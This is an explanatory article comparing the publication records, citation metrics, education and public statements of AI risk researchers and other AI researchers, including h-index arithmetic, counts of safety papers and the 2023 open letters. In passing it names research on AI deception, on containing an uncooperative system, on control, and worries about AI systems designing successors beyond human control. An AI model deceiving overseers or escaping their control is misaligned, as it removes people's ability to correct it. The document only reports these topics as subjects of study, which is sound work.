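# Credentials and track records of AI risk researchers and other AI researchers, and their weight in policy

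## The groups compared and how a researcher's record is measured

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much harm the technology could do. Some think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Either would be an existential catastrophe, and the chance of one is called existential risk. Others consider such outcomes very unlikely or dismiss them as fiction. Both sides include people with long scientific careers, and both cite those careers in public arguments. This raises the question of whether researchers who study or warn of severe AI risk have stronger records than other AI researchers, weaker ones or just different ones, and how much weight officials give to any difference.

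The question matters in practice because few officials can judge the technical arguments themselves. A legislator voting on a safety rule for AI developers will seldom be able to check a claim about how a training method shapes a system's behaviour, but can much more easily judge the person making it. Participants in the debate also comment on their opponents' credentials. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) is an interview in the French newspaper Libération with Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley. Asked about young researchers who fear an existential threat, Jordan answered that many of the young people at AI companies "come from the humanities, philosophy, or other disciplines", that they are 25 and naive, and that they do no engineering work. These are claims about credentials, and the warning of an existential threat could be right even if they are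 all accurate. They also don't fit some of the best-known people who give the warning, who are older and have engineering experience.

### Topic and belief

It is easy to confuse what a researcher works on with what they believe. An AI risk researcher is someone who studies severe harm from advanced AI, however likely they think it is. A concerned researcher is someone who thinks such harm is likely enough to need action, whatever they work on. Many people are both, but neither implies the other. For example, an AI risk researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, while a specialist in image recognition may put it at one in three without ever writing a paper on the subject.

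Geoffrey Hinton is the standard example of a machine-learning scientist who became concerned about AI risk late in his career. His biography at the National Academy of Sciences says he received a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh in 1978 and was one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, the procedure a neural network uses to adjust itself in response to its errors. The Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton* page lists his research interests as reinforcement learning, neural networks and optimisation, and does not include risk. In May 2023, according to Academic Influence's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he announced that he had left Google and cited concerns about the risks of AI. He would be grouped with ordinary machine-learning researchers if a study sorted people by topic, but with those who warn about AI if it sorted them by belief.

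Yann LeCun works on the same topic but holds the opposite belief. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. LeCun later served as chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) gives his view in its headline.

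Bengio, the remaining member of the trio, comes closest to being a risk specialist. *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, names him as scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safe AI, and as chair of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of what is known about AI risks. But it attributes his citations to his deep learning research. A study that classified him by his present work would credit AI risk research with a reputation he built in another subject. A researcher who had studied AI risk from the start of their career would have no earlier reputation of this kind.

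Researchers in AI ethics are also hard to classify. They study harms such as bias, surveillance and unfair treatment by AI systems, so they work on the dangers of AI but may be unconcerned about existential risk. Some think talk of extinction is misplaced because it draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Jordan, who works outside AI ethics, holds a similar view. He studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon and calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". The label "AI safety" is also broader than AI risk research, since it covers any research on keeping AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. An engineer who makes a driving system better at spotting pedestrians does safety work but may have no opinion on extinction. Because studies define these groups differently, a finding about "safety researchers" applies only to the people that study counted.

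### The parts of a record

The simplest credentials are degrees and the institutions that granted them, posts held, and prizes. Hinton, for example, has a doctorate from Edinburgh, has been a professor at Toronto, worked at Google for ten years, and won a Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. A researcher's record also includes peer-reviewed papers, which other specialists examined before publication. In AI, the leading outlets are conferences more than journals. Citations are references to a paper in later works, and the statistical study of publications and citations is called bibliometrics. The last measure is past forecasts, which are dated predictions. Anyone can later compare these with what happened, while posts, prizes and citations depend on colleagues' decisions. How much any of these measures bears on a judgement about existential risk is a separate question.

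The most widely used single number is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, proposed in 2005. It is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. To find it, list the papers from most to least cited and go down the list for as long as the citations are no fewer than the paper's position. Here are two invented records:

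| Position | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 900 |
| 2 | 18 | 400 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | – |
| 6 | 2 | – |
| Total citations | 88 | 1,304 |
| h-index | 5 | 3 |

A's h-index is 5, because A's fifth most cited paper has five citations and the sixth has only two. B has only three papers, so B's h-index is at most 3, even though B has almost fifteen times as many citations as A.

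Hirsch intended the h-index to limit the effect of a few "big hits." He objected to total citations because such papers can inflate them, and the researcher may have been only one of many coauthors. He also acknowledged that an author with a handful of seminal papers gets less credit than the work deserves. An h-index cannot exceed the number of papers a researcher has written. Borji (2025), in *How good is the h-index?*, gives the mathematician John Nash, whose equilibrium concept is basic to game theory, an h-index of 13, and the physicist Richard Feynman 62. It is plausible that Nash's is lower, though Borji took the figures from Google Scholar and warns that they may not be entirely accurate.

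### What distorts the raw counts

Career length matters most for any comparison between a young field and an old one. Hirsch's simplest model has a researcher who publishes p papers a year, each of which gains c new citations in every later year. After n years, consider the most recent paper that still counts towards h, published in year y. It has c(n − y) citations, and py papers have appeared by then. At the boundary both quantities equal h, and eliminating y gives

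h = cn / (1 + c/p).

A researcher who publishes four papers a year, each cited four times a year, has an h-index that rises by two a year, reaching 10 after five years and 60 after thirty, even though they work at the same rate throughout. Hirsch therefore suggested dividing h by the years since the first paper. He called the result m and judged from the records of physicists that an m of about 1 marks a successful scientist, 2 an outstanding one and 3 or more a unique one. A group made up mostly of recent graduates will have low h-indices even if its members are as productive as other researchers. Dividing by career length corrects much of this, but it works badly for people who have stopped publishing.

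A field's size has little effect on how many citations its average paper receives. In a closed field of N papers that each cite R others, there are N × R citations spread over N papers, so the average is R whatever the field's size. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, likewise found very little correlation between a discipline's average citations per article and its number of articles. The average depends more on citation habits, such as the length of reference lists. *Scaling the h-index for different scientific ISI fields* puts the gap between fields at a factor of up to nine, with molecular biology and genetics at one end and mathematics at the other. Size does matter for the most-cited papers, since no paper can have more citations than there are later papers to cite it. Hirsch noted that people in non-mainstream areas will not reach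 the very high h-index values of the leaders in fashionable ones. A small specialism could therefore match a large one in average citations and still have no researchers as highly cited as the large one's leaders.

Citation measures also differ between AI subfields. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and calculated an h-index for each conference. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, scored 634, while several leading conferences in other subfields scored around 200. If a researcher has a low h-index compared with a computer-vision researcher, the gap may only reflect their different subfields.

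Every author of a paper normally gets full credit for all its citations, so people who work in large teams collect credit faster. To test how this affects the h-index, Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared rankings by h-index with rankings by scientific awards for 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. Across all four fields, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, and the decline persisted when they removed the people with enormous author lists. In physics, the extreme case, the correlation fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019, by which time the average highly cited physicist had 952 coauthors per paper.

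They propose dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the index, and they call the result h-frac. If five people wrote each of researcher A's papers, the counts become 10, 3.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1 and 0.4, and the index drops from 5 to 2. Across the four fields, the correlation between h-frac and awards in 2019 was 0.32, which is still weak but twice the figure for the ordinary index. AI teams are much smaller than physics collaborations, but they are growing. At the two general AI conferences in Li and colleagues' data, the average paper had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024.

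The choice of database can outweigh all of this. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a 2014 paper that Bengio co-wrote, has more than 105,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*. Li and colleagues list the same paper with 9,420 citations, using the open database OpenAlex, which they caution may undercount famous papers because it treats different versions separately. Google Scholar is more inclusive, since it also tracks citations in books and in preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. A comparison of two groups needs citation counts from the same database, and even then a group that publishes mainly in preprints will look better in one database than in another.

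### Correcting for field and year

The usual way to correct for differences between fields is normalisation, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year. Radicchi and colleagues give an example from articles published in 1999, which averaged 5.65 citations in aerospace engineering and 38.67 in developmental biology. An engineering paper with 20 citations scores 20 / 5.65, or about 3.5, and a biology paper with 100 citations scores 100 / 38.67, or about 2.6, so the engineering paper did better for its field. The year matters as well because older papers have had longer to collect citations. In haematology, 30 citations were slightly below the average for a 1999 article and almost double the average for one from 2004.

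Radicchi and colleagues extend the same idea to people. They rank an author's papers by normalised citations and divide each rank by the average number of papers per author in the discipline, so that fields where everyone publishes a lot gain no advantage. Commercial databases offer their own versions for papers, such as the "field weighted citation impact" in Scopus, mentioned in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018).

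The assumption behind normalisation holds only in part. Radicchi and colleagues argued that citation counts, once divided by the discipline's average, follow the same distribution in every discipline, so a score of 3 is equally rare everywhere. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan tested this on a large scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) and found that many fields are fairly similar, but with "quite some exceptions".

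For AI risk research, the harder problem is deciding what counts as the field. In an invented example, a paper on AI safety has 40 citations in a year when the average machine-learning paper has 20 and the average safety paper has 10. Its score is 2 if the field is machine learning and 4 if the field is AI safety, and the calculation can't settle which to use. Using the narrower field favours small specialisms. Radicchi and colleagues acknowledged this danger, noting that an outstanding score in a very narrow field may mean less for science than a lower score in a highly competitive discipline.

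Borji gives the three Turing laureates h-indices of 241 (Bengio), 188 (Hinton) and 154 (LeCun) as of January 2025. He warns about the accuracy of an accompanying table of historic scientists, and the same caution applies to these figures. Small errors would hardly matter, though, because Li and colleagues put the median author's h-index at about 10 in each of their five AI subfields. Hinton's h-index divided by the 47 years since his doctorate is 4. His m would be somewhat lower, because m divides by the years since the first paper, which usually comes some years before the doctorate. It would still be near the top of the physicists Hirsch listed in 2005, led by Edward Witten at 3.89. That high placing reflects differences in field, decade and database at least as much as anything about Hinton.

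Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) reports that Bengio and Hinton share a fear of existential risk that LeCun disparages. Bengio and Hinton also have higher h-indexes than LeCun, but this is weak evidence of a link between record and belief. If record and belief were unrelated, the one unconcerned member of a trio would still have the lowest h-index one time in three.

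## Publication records and education of the two groups

Three laureates are too few to show whether the groups differ. The best evidence would come from comparing the records of a few hundred matched pairs, each made up of a safety researcher and another AI researcher who finished their doctorates in the same year and work in similar places. The main bibliometric studies of AI safety take an easier approach and compare papers. They gather a large set of papers and label some as safety work based on their topic, not their authors' beliefs. They then count the safety papers and report where they appeared and sometimes how many citations they have.

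### What counts as a safety paper

Silva and Serena Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. To do this, it counts the safety papers among 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A second model then read more closely and removed papers in which safety was only a side note. To count as safety, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

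By this measure, the conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all their papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the rise came after 2023, as the count went from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. The exact counts are less reliable than the trend. When a model from another company repeated the judgement about side notes, its results matched the first model's on 85% of papers, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

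Most of the papers are some distance from AI risk research, although the definition sounds close to it. Nearly three quarters (72%) concern interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), or training models to behave as intended. An interpretability paper counts even if it studies a toy model and mentions no danger, and 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind. The topics nearest to severe harm are deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for containing an uncooperative system, and biological risk. Together they account for 28 papers in six years, or 1.3%. A researcher could therefore have many safety papers in this corpus without having written about severe harm.

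A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, reports a similar count for the three largest machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. The shares for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1%, very close to Silva's 1.5%, 4.0% and 6.4%. But both projects used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sorted papers into almost the same four categories, so they could easily share a mistake.

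Other definitions give a very different set of papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, selected papers with a keyword list and then used a language model to classify each as mainly about ethics or safety. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in the newer corpus, where the newer method had put only 27% in the safety category, 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller follow an older research agenda, in which safety includes making any model robust to unusual inputs. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, likewise finds that a significant portion of it concerns safe reinforcement learning, which tries to stop systems that learn by trial and error from doing damage. Someone could therefore choose a reasonable definition to show either that safety researchers are mainstream engineers or that they are a small group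 of specialists.

### Where the papers appear

Silva reports that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. Those seven conferences supplied 97.5% of all papers in the corpus, so safety papers were about as likely to appear there as papers in general, and the 97.1% figure does not prove that the mainstream has accepted safety research.

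The 97.1% figure is more useful as a contrast with AI ethics, where 65.8% of papers appeared at the mainstream conferences and the rest at specialist ones. Safety researchers who publish at conferences use the same venues as other AI researchers, which accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, according to the LessWrong count. Neither count includes rejected papers, so the counts don't show whether reviewers turned down safety submissions more or less often than others. The corpus also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so the 97.1% doesn't describe safety research as a whole.

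### Whether safety papers have more citations

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory makes the most direct comparison. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* covers about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported averages of 33 and 16.

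These numbers favour safety research, but ETO's definition is the broadest of all. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That covers work on robustness, explainability and bias, but not research agendas and probably not most policy research. An engineer who makes a driving system better at spotting pedestrians therefore counts as a safety researcher, while someone who writes about how AI might eventually destabilise governments does not. ETO cautions readers who are mainly interested in longer-term dangers that its numbers may cover different research from what they have in mind.

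The comparison also doesn't match articles by year or field, as a normalised score would. ETO's newer data for 2019–2024 give some idea of the effect of matching. They list average citations by country for ETO's *AI safety* and overall AI topics. American safety articles average 48.1 citations, against 33.9 for American AI articles, and Chinese ones average 35.5 against 22.3. The safety average is higher in all nine countries that appear in both lists, by amounts ranging from 11% in the United Kingdom to 94% in Japan.

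Comparing articles from the same year would probably widen this lead. Safety output grew faster than AI output in all nine countries (by 365% against 119% in China, for example), so the average safety article is newer and has had less time to collect citations. Comparing articles from the same field would probably narrow the lead, because the AI total includes much applied work that few people cite. For example, State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, published 1,834 AI articles that averaged 10.4 citations each. It's impossible to tell which correction is larger without the underlying articles.

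A comparison within organisations removes some of the difference between authors, since it sets a company's safety articles beside the same company's other work. Here are the averages for ten organisations on both of ETO's lists:

| Organisation | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 50.9 | 35.1 | 1.45 |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 | 1.32 |
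| Alibaba | 77.9 | 62.3 | 1.25 |
| Tencent | 73.6 | 65.6 | 1.12 |
| Tsinghua University | 56.5 | 52.4 | 1.08 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 | 0.95 |
| IBM | 45.0 | 48.0 | 0.94 |
| Baidu | 63.1 | 71.3 | 0.89 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia | 61.2 | 102.7 | 0.60 |

Safety articles have a higher citation average in five cases and a lower one in five. Some of these averages rest on fewer than a hundred safety articles, so one famous paper can change them a lot. Still, if the topic itself attracted citations, it should do so at Microsoft and Meta too. A plausible explanation for the national figures is that organisations with highly cited researchers produce a larger share of safety research than of AI research in general.

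Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) show the importance of the employer more clearly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They credited OpenAI with half of a paper and half of its citations if half of the paper's authors worked there.

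Across all generative AI papers, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. OpenAI averaged 278, Anthropic 131 and Google DeepMind 72. The highest university average was 30, at the University of Washington. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each have far more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. When Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1% as a university paper.

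Safety papers, broadly defined, seem to be cited at least as often as other AI papers, but where the authors work makes a bigger difference than whether they study safety. A safety researcher at OpenAI may have many more citations than a computer-vision professor, and a safety researcher at a university may have far fewer than an OpenAI engineer who doesn't work on safety. Much of the advantage of working at a company comes from its products, computing power and fame. These comparisons don't isolate research on severe harm, which is a small part of every corpus.

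### Why so many safety records are short

Averages per paper also say little about the length of anyone's record, and here the growth of the field matters more than its quality. Silva's corpus has 160 safety papers from the three years 2020 to 2022 and 1,282 from 2025 alone. Suppose every paper has *a* authors. At most 160*a* different people can have written the early papers, while the 2025 papers have 1,282*a* places for authors. If each early author filled *k* of those places, then together they filled a share of

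160*ak* / 1,282*a* ≈ *k* / 8.

The early authors would have needed an average of eight accepted safety papers each in 2025 to have written all of that year's papers. If they averaged three, which would be a productive year, they filled about 37% of the author places, and people whose first safety paper at these conferences appeared in 2023 or later filled the other 63%. The real share of newcomers is probably higher, because some people wrote several of the early papers and because teams have grown.

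A researcher who starts publishing on safety in 2023 has three years of safety papers by 2025. At the pace of the steady researcher in Hirsch's model, that is enough for an h-index of only 6. If the average h-index of safety researchers counted only their safety papers, a low figure would therefore mostly reflect how new the field is.

In the LessWrong count, only 5% of safety papers date from 2019–2022, compared with 29% of all accepted machine learning papers. But other subjects are also new. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, or almost tenfold. Many researchers who work on making these models more capable must also have short records on the subject, and they would be a fairer comparison for safety researchers than senior professors of computer vision.

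The arithmetic shows that most safety authors are new to safety at these conferences, but not necessarily new to science. Yearly totals don't distinguish newcomers who are established scientists, like Bengio, from those who are students.

### Work outside peer review

A further problem is that much safety research never reaches a conference or journal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) faced this problem when comparing safety with ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they took 1,775 papers from the proceedings of the two main specialist conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection of reviewed papers with preprints and other papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They note that the newest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. The LessWrong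 count comes with a similar warning that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work.

Some safety topics rarely appear at the big conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count, nine are about control (keeping a system from doing damage even if it tries to) and five are about model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour). It's hard to tell from conference data whether few researchers work on these topics or whether they publish elsewhere.

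The databases also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, the open database that Li and colleagues used for their h-indices, contained no papers from Anthropic. They had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, and still missed a paper on training language models to follow instructions, which was written entirely by OpenAI staff and had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would have raised OpenAI's citation total from 17,709 to more than 30,000. If one missing paper can change a leading company's total this much, an automated h-index for one of its employees could be badly wrong.

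Officials need not give full credit for everything the databases miss. Conference reviewers have checked the papers in Silva's corpus, at least briefly. A report on a company's own website may be excellent, but readers have to take more on trust, and the company has chosen what to publish. A forum post may attract better criticism than two hurried reviewers would offer, or almost none. Citation counts don't measure the quality of such work or of the checking, so a low count is weak evidence against a researcher who publishes mostly in these places.

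The same gaps affect the best-known ranking of existential-risk authors, a forum post titled *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (FJehn, 2023). The post counts each author's papers in TERRA, a database from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. To fill the database, software searches Scopus, a commercial index of academic publications, for papers that may be relevant, and people then decide which of them belong.

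Seth Baum ranked first, followed by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, who work on feeding people after a global catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was fourth and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy fifth. The database covers all existential risks, so the list also includes specialists in asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war. FJehn picked one representative publication for each of the 25 people. Only five of these are about the dangers of advanced AI and a sixth is about autonomous weapons, so the list is a poor sample of AI risk researchers.

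The list also measures only the volume of publications. FJehn said it was not a strict evaluation of anyone's contribution, but one commenter argued that it mostly picks up random facts about how research is formatted and tagged, and another remarked that several people on it churn out mediocre papers. Ajeya Cotra's work on AI timelines has considerably influenced people who worry about AI, but she is missing because she published it outside academic journals. The database held only one paper by Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, apparently because its keywords didn't catch the others. FJehn defended the list as a rough picture of what people inside the field regard as part of it, which seems fair, but agreed that it doesn't cover research outside traditional academia.

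### Education and entry routes

Education is harder to compare than publication records, because papers list authors' employers but seldom their degrees. In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown (CSET), which runs ETO, profiled leading American AI researchers. It selected the 100 most published, the 100 most cited and the 100 with the highest h-index for AI papers from 2010 to 2021, a total of 217 people after overlap.

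Men made up 94% of the group, and more than 60% were late in their careers or already retired. CSET classed 70% as born or educated outside the United States, with China the most common origin. About 74% had held university posts while they published this work, and 62% had worked at ten universities and companies. Among the hundred most cited, however, 61 worked in industry, which fits the advantage Strauss and colleagues later found for company papers.

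The list of these 217 people is now dated, and they were never typical AI researchers. CSET chose them from the very top of a pool of researchers who together wrote more than 460,000 papers. Safety specialists in that period also had almost no chance of qualifying through safety papers, since Silva's ten conferences accepted only 34 of them in 2020. The average AI researcher has a thinner record than someone on CSET's list, so a thinner record would not set the average safety researcher apart.

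CSET's figures on foreign education show where people studied but not their subjects, and the counts of safety papers don't record degrees. Neither can be used to test Jordan's claim about the backgrounds of young people at AI companies. That would require the employees' CVs, and a fair test would also need the CVs of colleagues who started at the same time and don't share their fears.

The LessWrong count gives some evidence about how people enter the field. Its compilers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, and judged which organisation had led each paper. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led the most, with 48. Mila, Bengio's academic institute, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. A fellowship can therefore produce as many accepted papers as a leading university institute or company laboratory,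 and its researchers may have publications at top conferences without the usual academic career.

The ranking is somewhat biased towards MATS, because a paper could count towards a fellowship if its authors thanked the programme in the acknowledgements, but towards a company only if the company's own staff had led the work. When the compilers counted every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

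Fellowships also account for few of the papers, 48 in all, or about 2% of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the list. By 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to explain the drop in share. Most of the growth has come from people outside the specialist organisations. Many of them presumably also publish ordinary machine-learning papers, and so belong to both groups.

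## Public statements and lists of prominent scientists

Open letters and lists of names show roughly what researchers believe, which is hard to tell from counts of papers on each topic. Both sides have used these letters and lists to argue that the most accomplished scientists agree with them.

### The lists of 2015

In 2015 the most famous people warning about AI were Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. In his Marginal Revolution post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the technologist Ramez Naam objected that none of them was an AI researcher and quoted four people who were. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the fears came from confusing intelligence with autonomy. Michael Littman, a professor at Brown University, called predictions of computers turning on people "simply not realistic". LeCun remarked that most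 of the people who asked whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not even computer scientists. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain project, doubted that the field was on a path to sentience. Ng's comment doesn't really address the warning, since a system could be dangerous without being sentient.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied with his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics. To be included, a person had to work in AI and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a large company. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a "near-term singularity", roughly the point at which machines start designing better machines.

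He found ten living researchers who had worried about superintelligence and added two dead ones, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Stuart Russell co-wrote an AI textbook used by 1,200 universities, Richard Sutton co-wrote the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind. Any one of the twelve is enough to disprove the claim that real AI researchers never worried about superintelligence.

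Alexander's list can't show that eminent researchers tend to be worried, because he included only eminent people who were on record. It also contains fewer than twelve concerned researchers, because his rule let in people who expected superintelligence and looked forward to it, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who regards intelligent robots as humanity's rightful heirs.

Alexander thought the sceptics and the believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without any panic or bans, so he didn't see the field as split into two camps. Krakovna (2015) repeated this point in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Agreement was easier when neither side was asking companies to stop anything.

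Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and reported that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had also used surveys. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that Etzioni had criticized Bostrom's data on expert opinion and ignored the reasoning that made the book influential.

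### The extinction statement of 2023

Two documents in 2023 collected far more names. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre kept it short so that people could more easily voice concern about the most severe risks and see how many others shared that concern.

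The argument from credentials is explicit in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It claims these signatories, among others:

| Credential | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Turing Award | Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman |
| The two most cited computer scientists | Hinton and Bengio |
| The most cited scholar in computer security and privacy | Dawn Song |
| The standard textbook on AI | Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig |
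| The standard textbook on deep learning | Ian Goodfellow and Bengio, two of its authors |
| The standard textbook on reinforcement learning | Andrew Barto, one of its authors |

This is an impressive group, but Hinton and Bengio account for several of the entries. Hellman won his Turing Award for cryptography, and the centre's page lists him under "Other Notable Figures", not "AI Scientists". The centre classes more than half of the 50 people at the top of the page as AI scientists. The others include Bill Gates, a member of Congress, a law professor and several company executives. The centre verified signatories by email or personal contact, which establishes that they signed but not how much they know about AI risk.

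The press release also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those missing. Several academics criticised the statement. Matt Duckham, a professor at RMIT in Australia, called it "an astonishing overreaction" in the university's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction* and thought the signatories would look back on it sheepishly. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI supported reducing any risk but wanted the authors to say how extinction could happen.

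That second complaint reflects a drawback of the sentence's brevity. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it, even if they disagreed about every policy that might follow. A signature shows that a person takes the risk seriously enough to want it treated as a priority, which makes them a concerned researcher if they work in AI, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

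### Why people signed the pause letter

The pause letter was longer and more specific, so its signatories might seem to have committed themselves to more. For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) checked this by asking them. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions (26%). They interviewed 21 signatories and offered forms to those who had no time for an interview.

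Hardly any of these signatories had expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and called releasing poorly understood products "just bad engineering". Others worried about disinformation, job losses, fraud or the power of a few companies.

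A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and only a few shared its focus on existential risk. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact number. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few. He argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

The study was coursework without peer review, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". Three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and they may have been either more or less worried about extinction than those who did. But the interviews show that some accomplished scientists signed without sharing the letter's main fear. Treating every signature as evidence of belief in existential risk would misclassify them.

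A scientist who worries about present-day harms from AI may also take extinction seriously and sign the extinction statement, which mentions no other danger from AI. In the April 2023 interviews, Andrew Barto, one of the pioneers of reinforcement learning, talked about propaganda, untested products and systems that pursue badly chosen objectives. He signed the extinction statement a month later.

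According to the interviews, the institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures and collected their signatures weeks before publishing the letter. The prominence of the early signatories therefore partly reflects whom the organisers chose to ask.

### Broader coalitions and company staff

The Future of Life Institute later started another campaign, against unsafe superintelligence. A banner on its website, now shown above old articles such as Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015), describes the signatories as "a stunningly broad coalition" of AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, policymakers, national security staff and actors. This is an appeal to breadth, since faith leaders and actors can show that a worry is widespread but add nothing to the technical case for it.

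*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, relies on a different credential, its signatories' jobs at the leading AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, but the company's new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed this one.

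The 1,200 signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Signing the statement therefore doesn't show that all 1,200 believe the risk of extinction is high.

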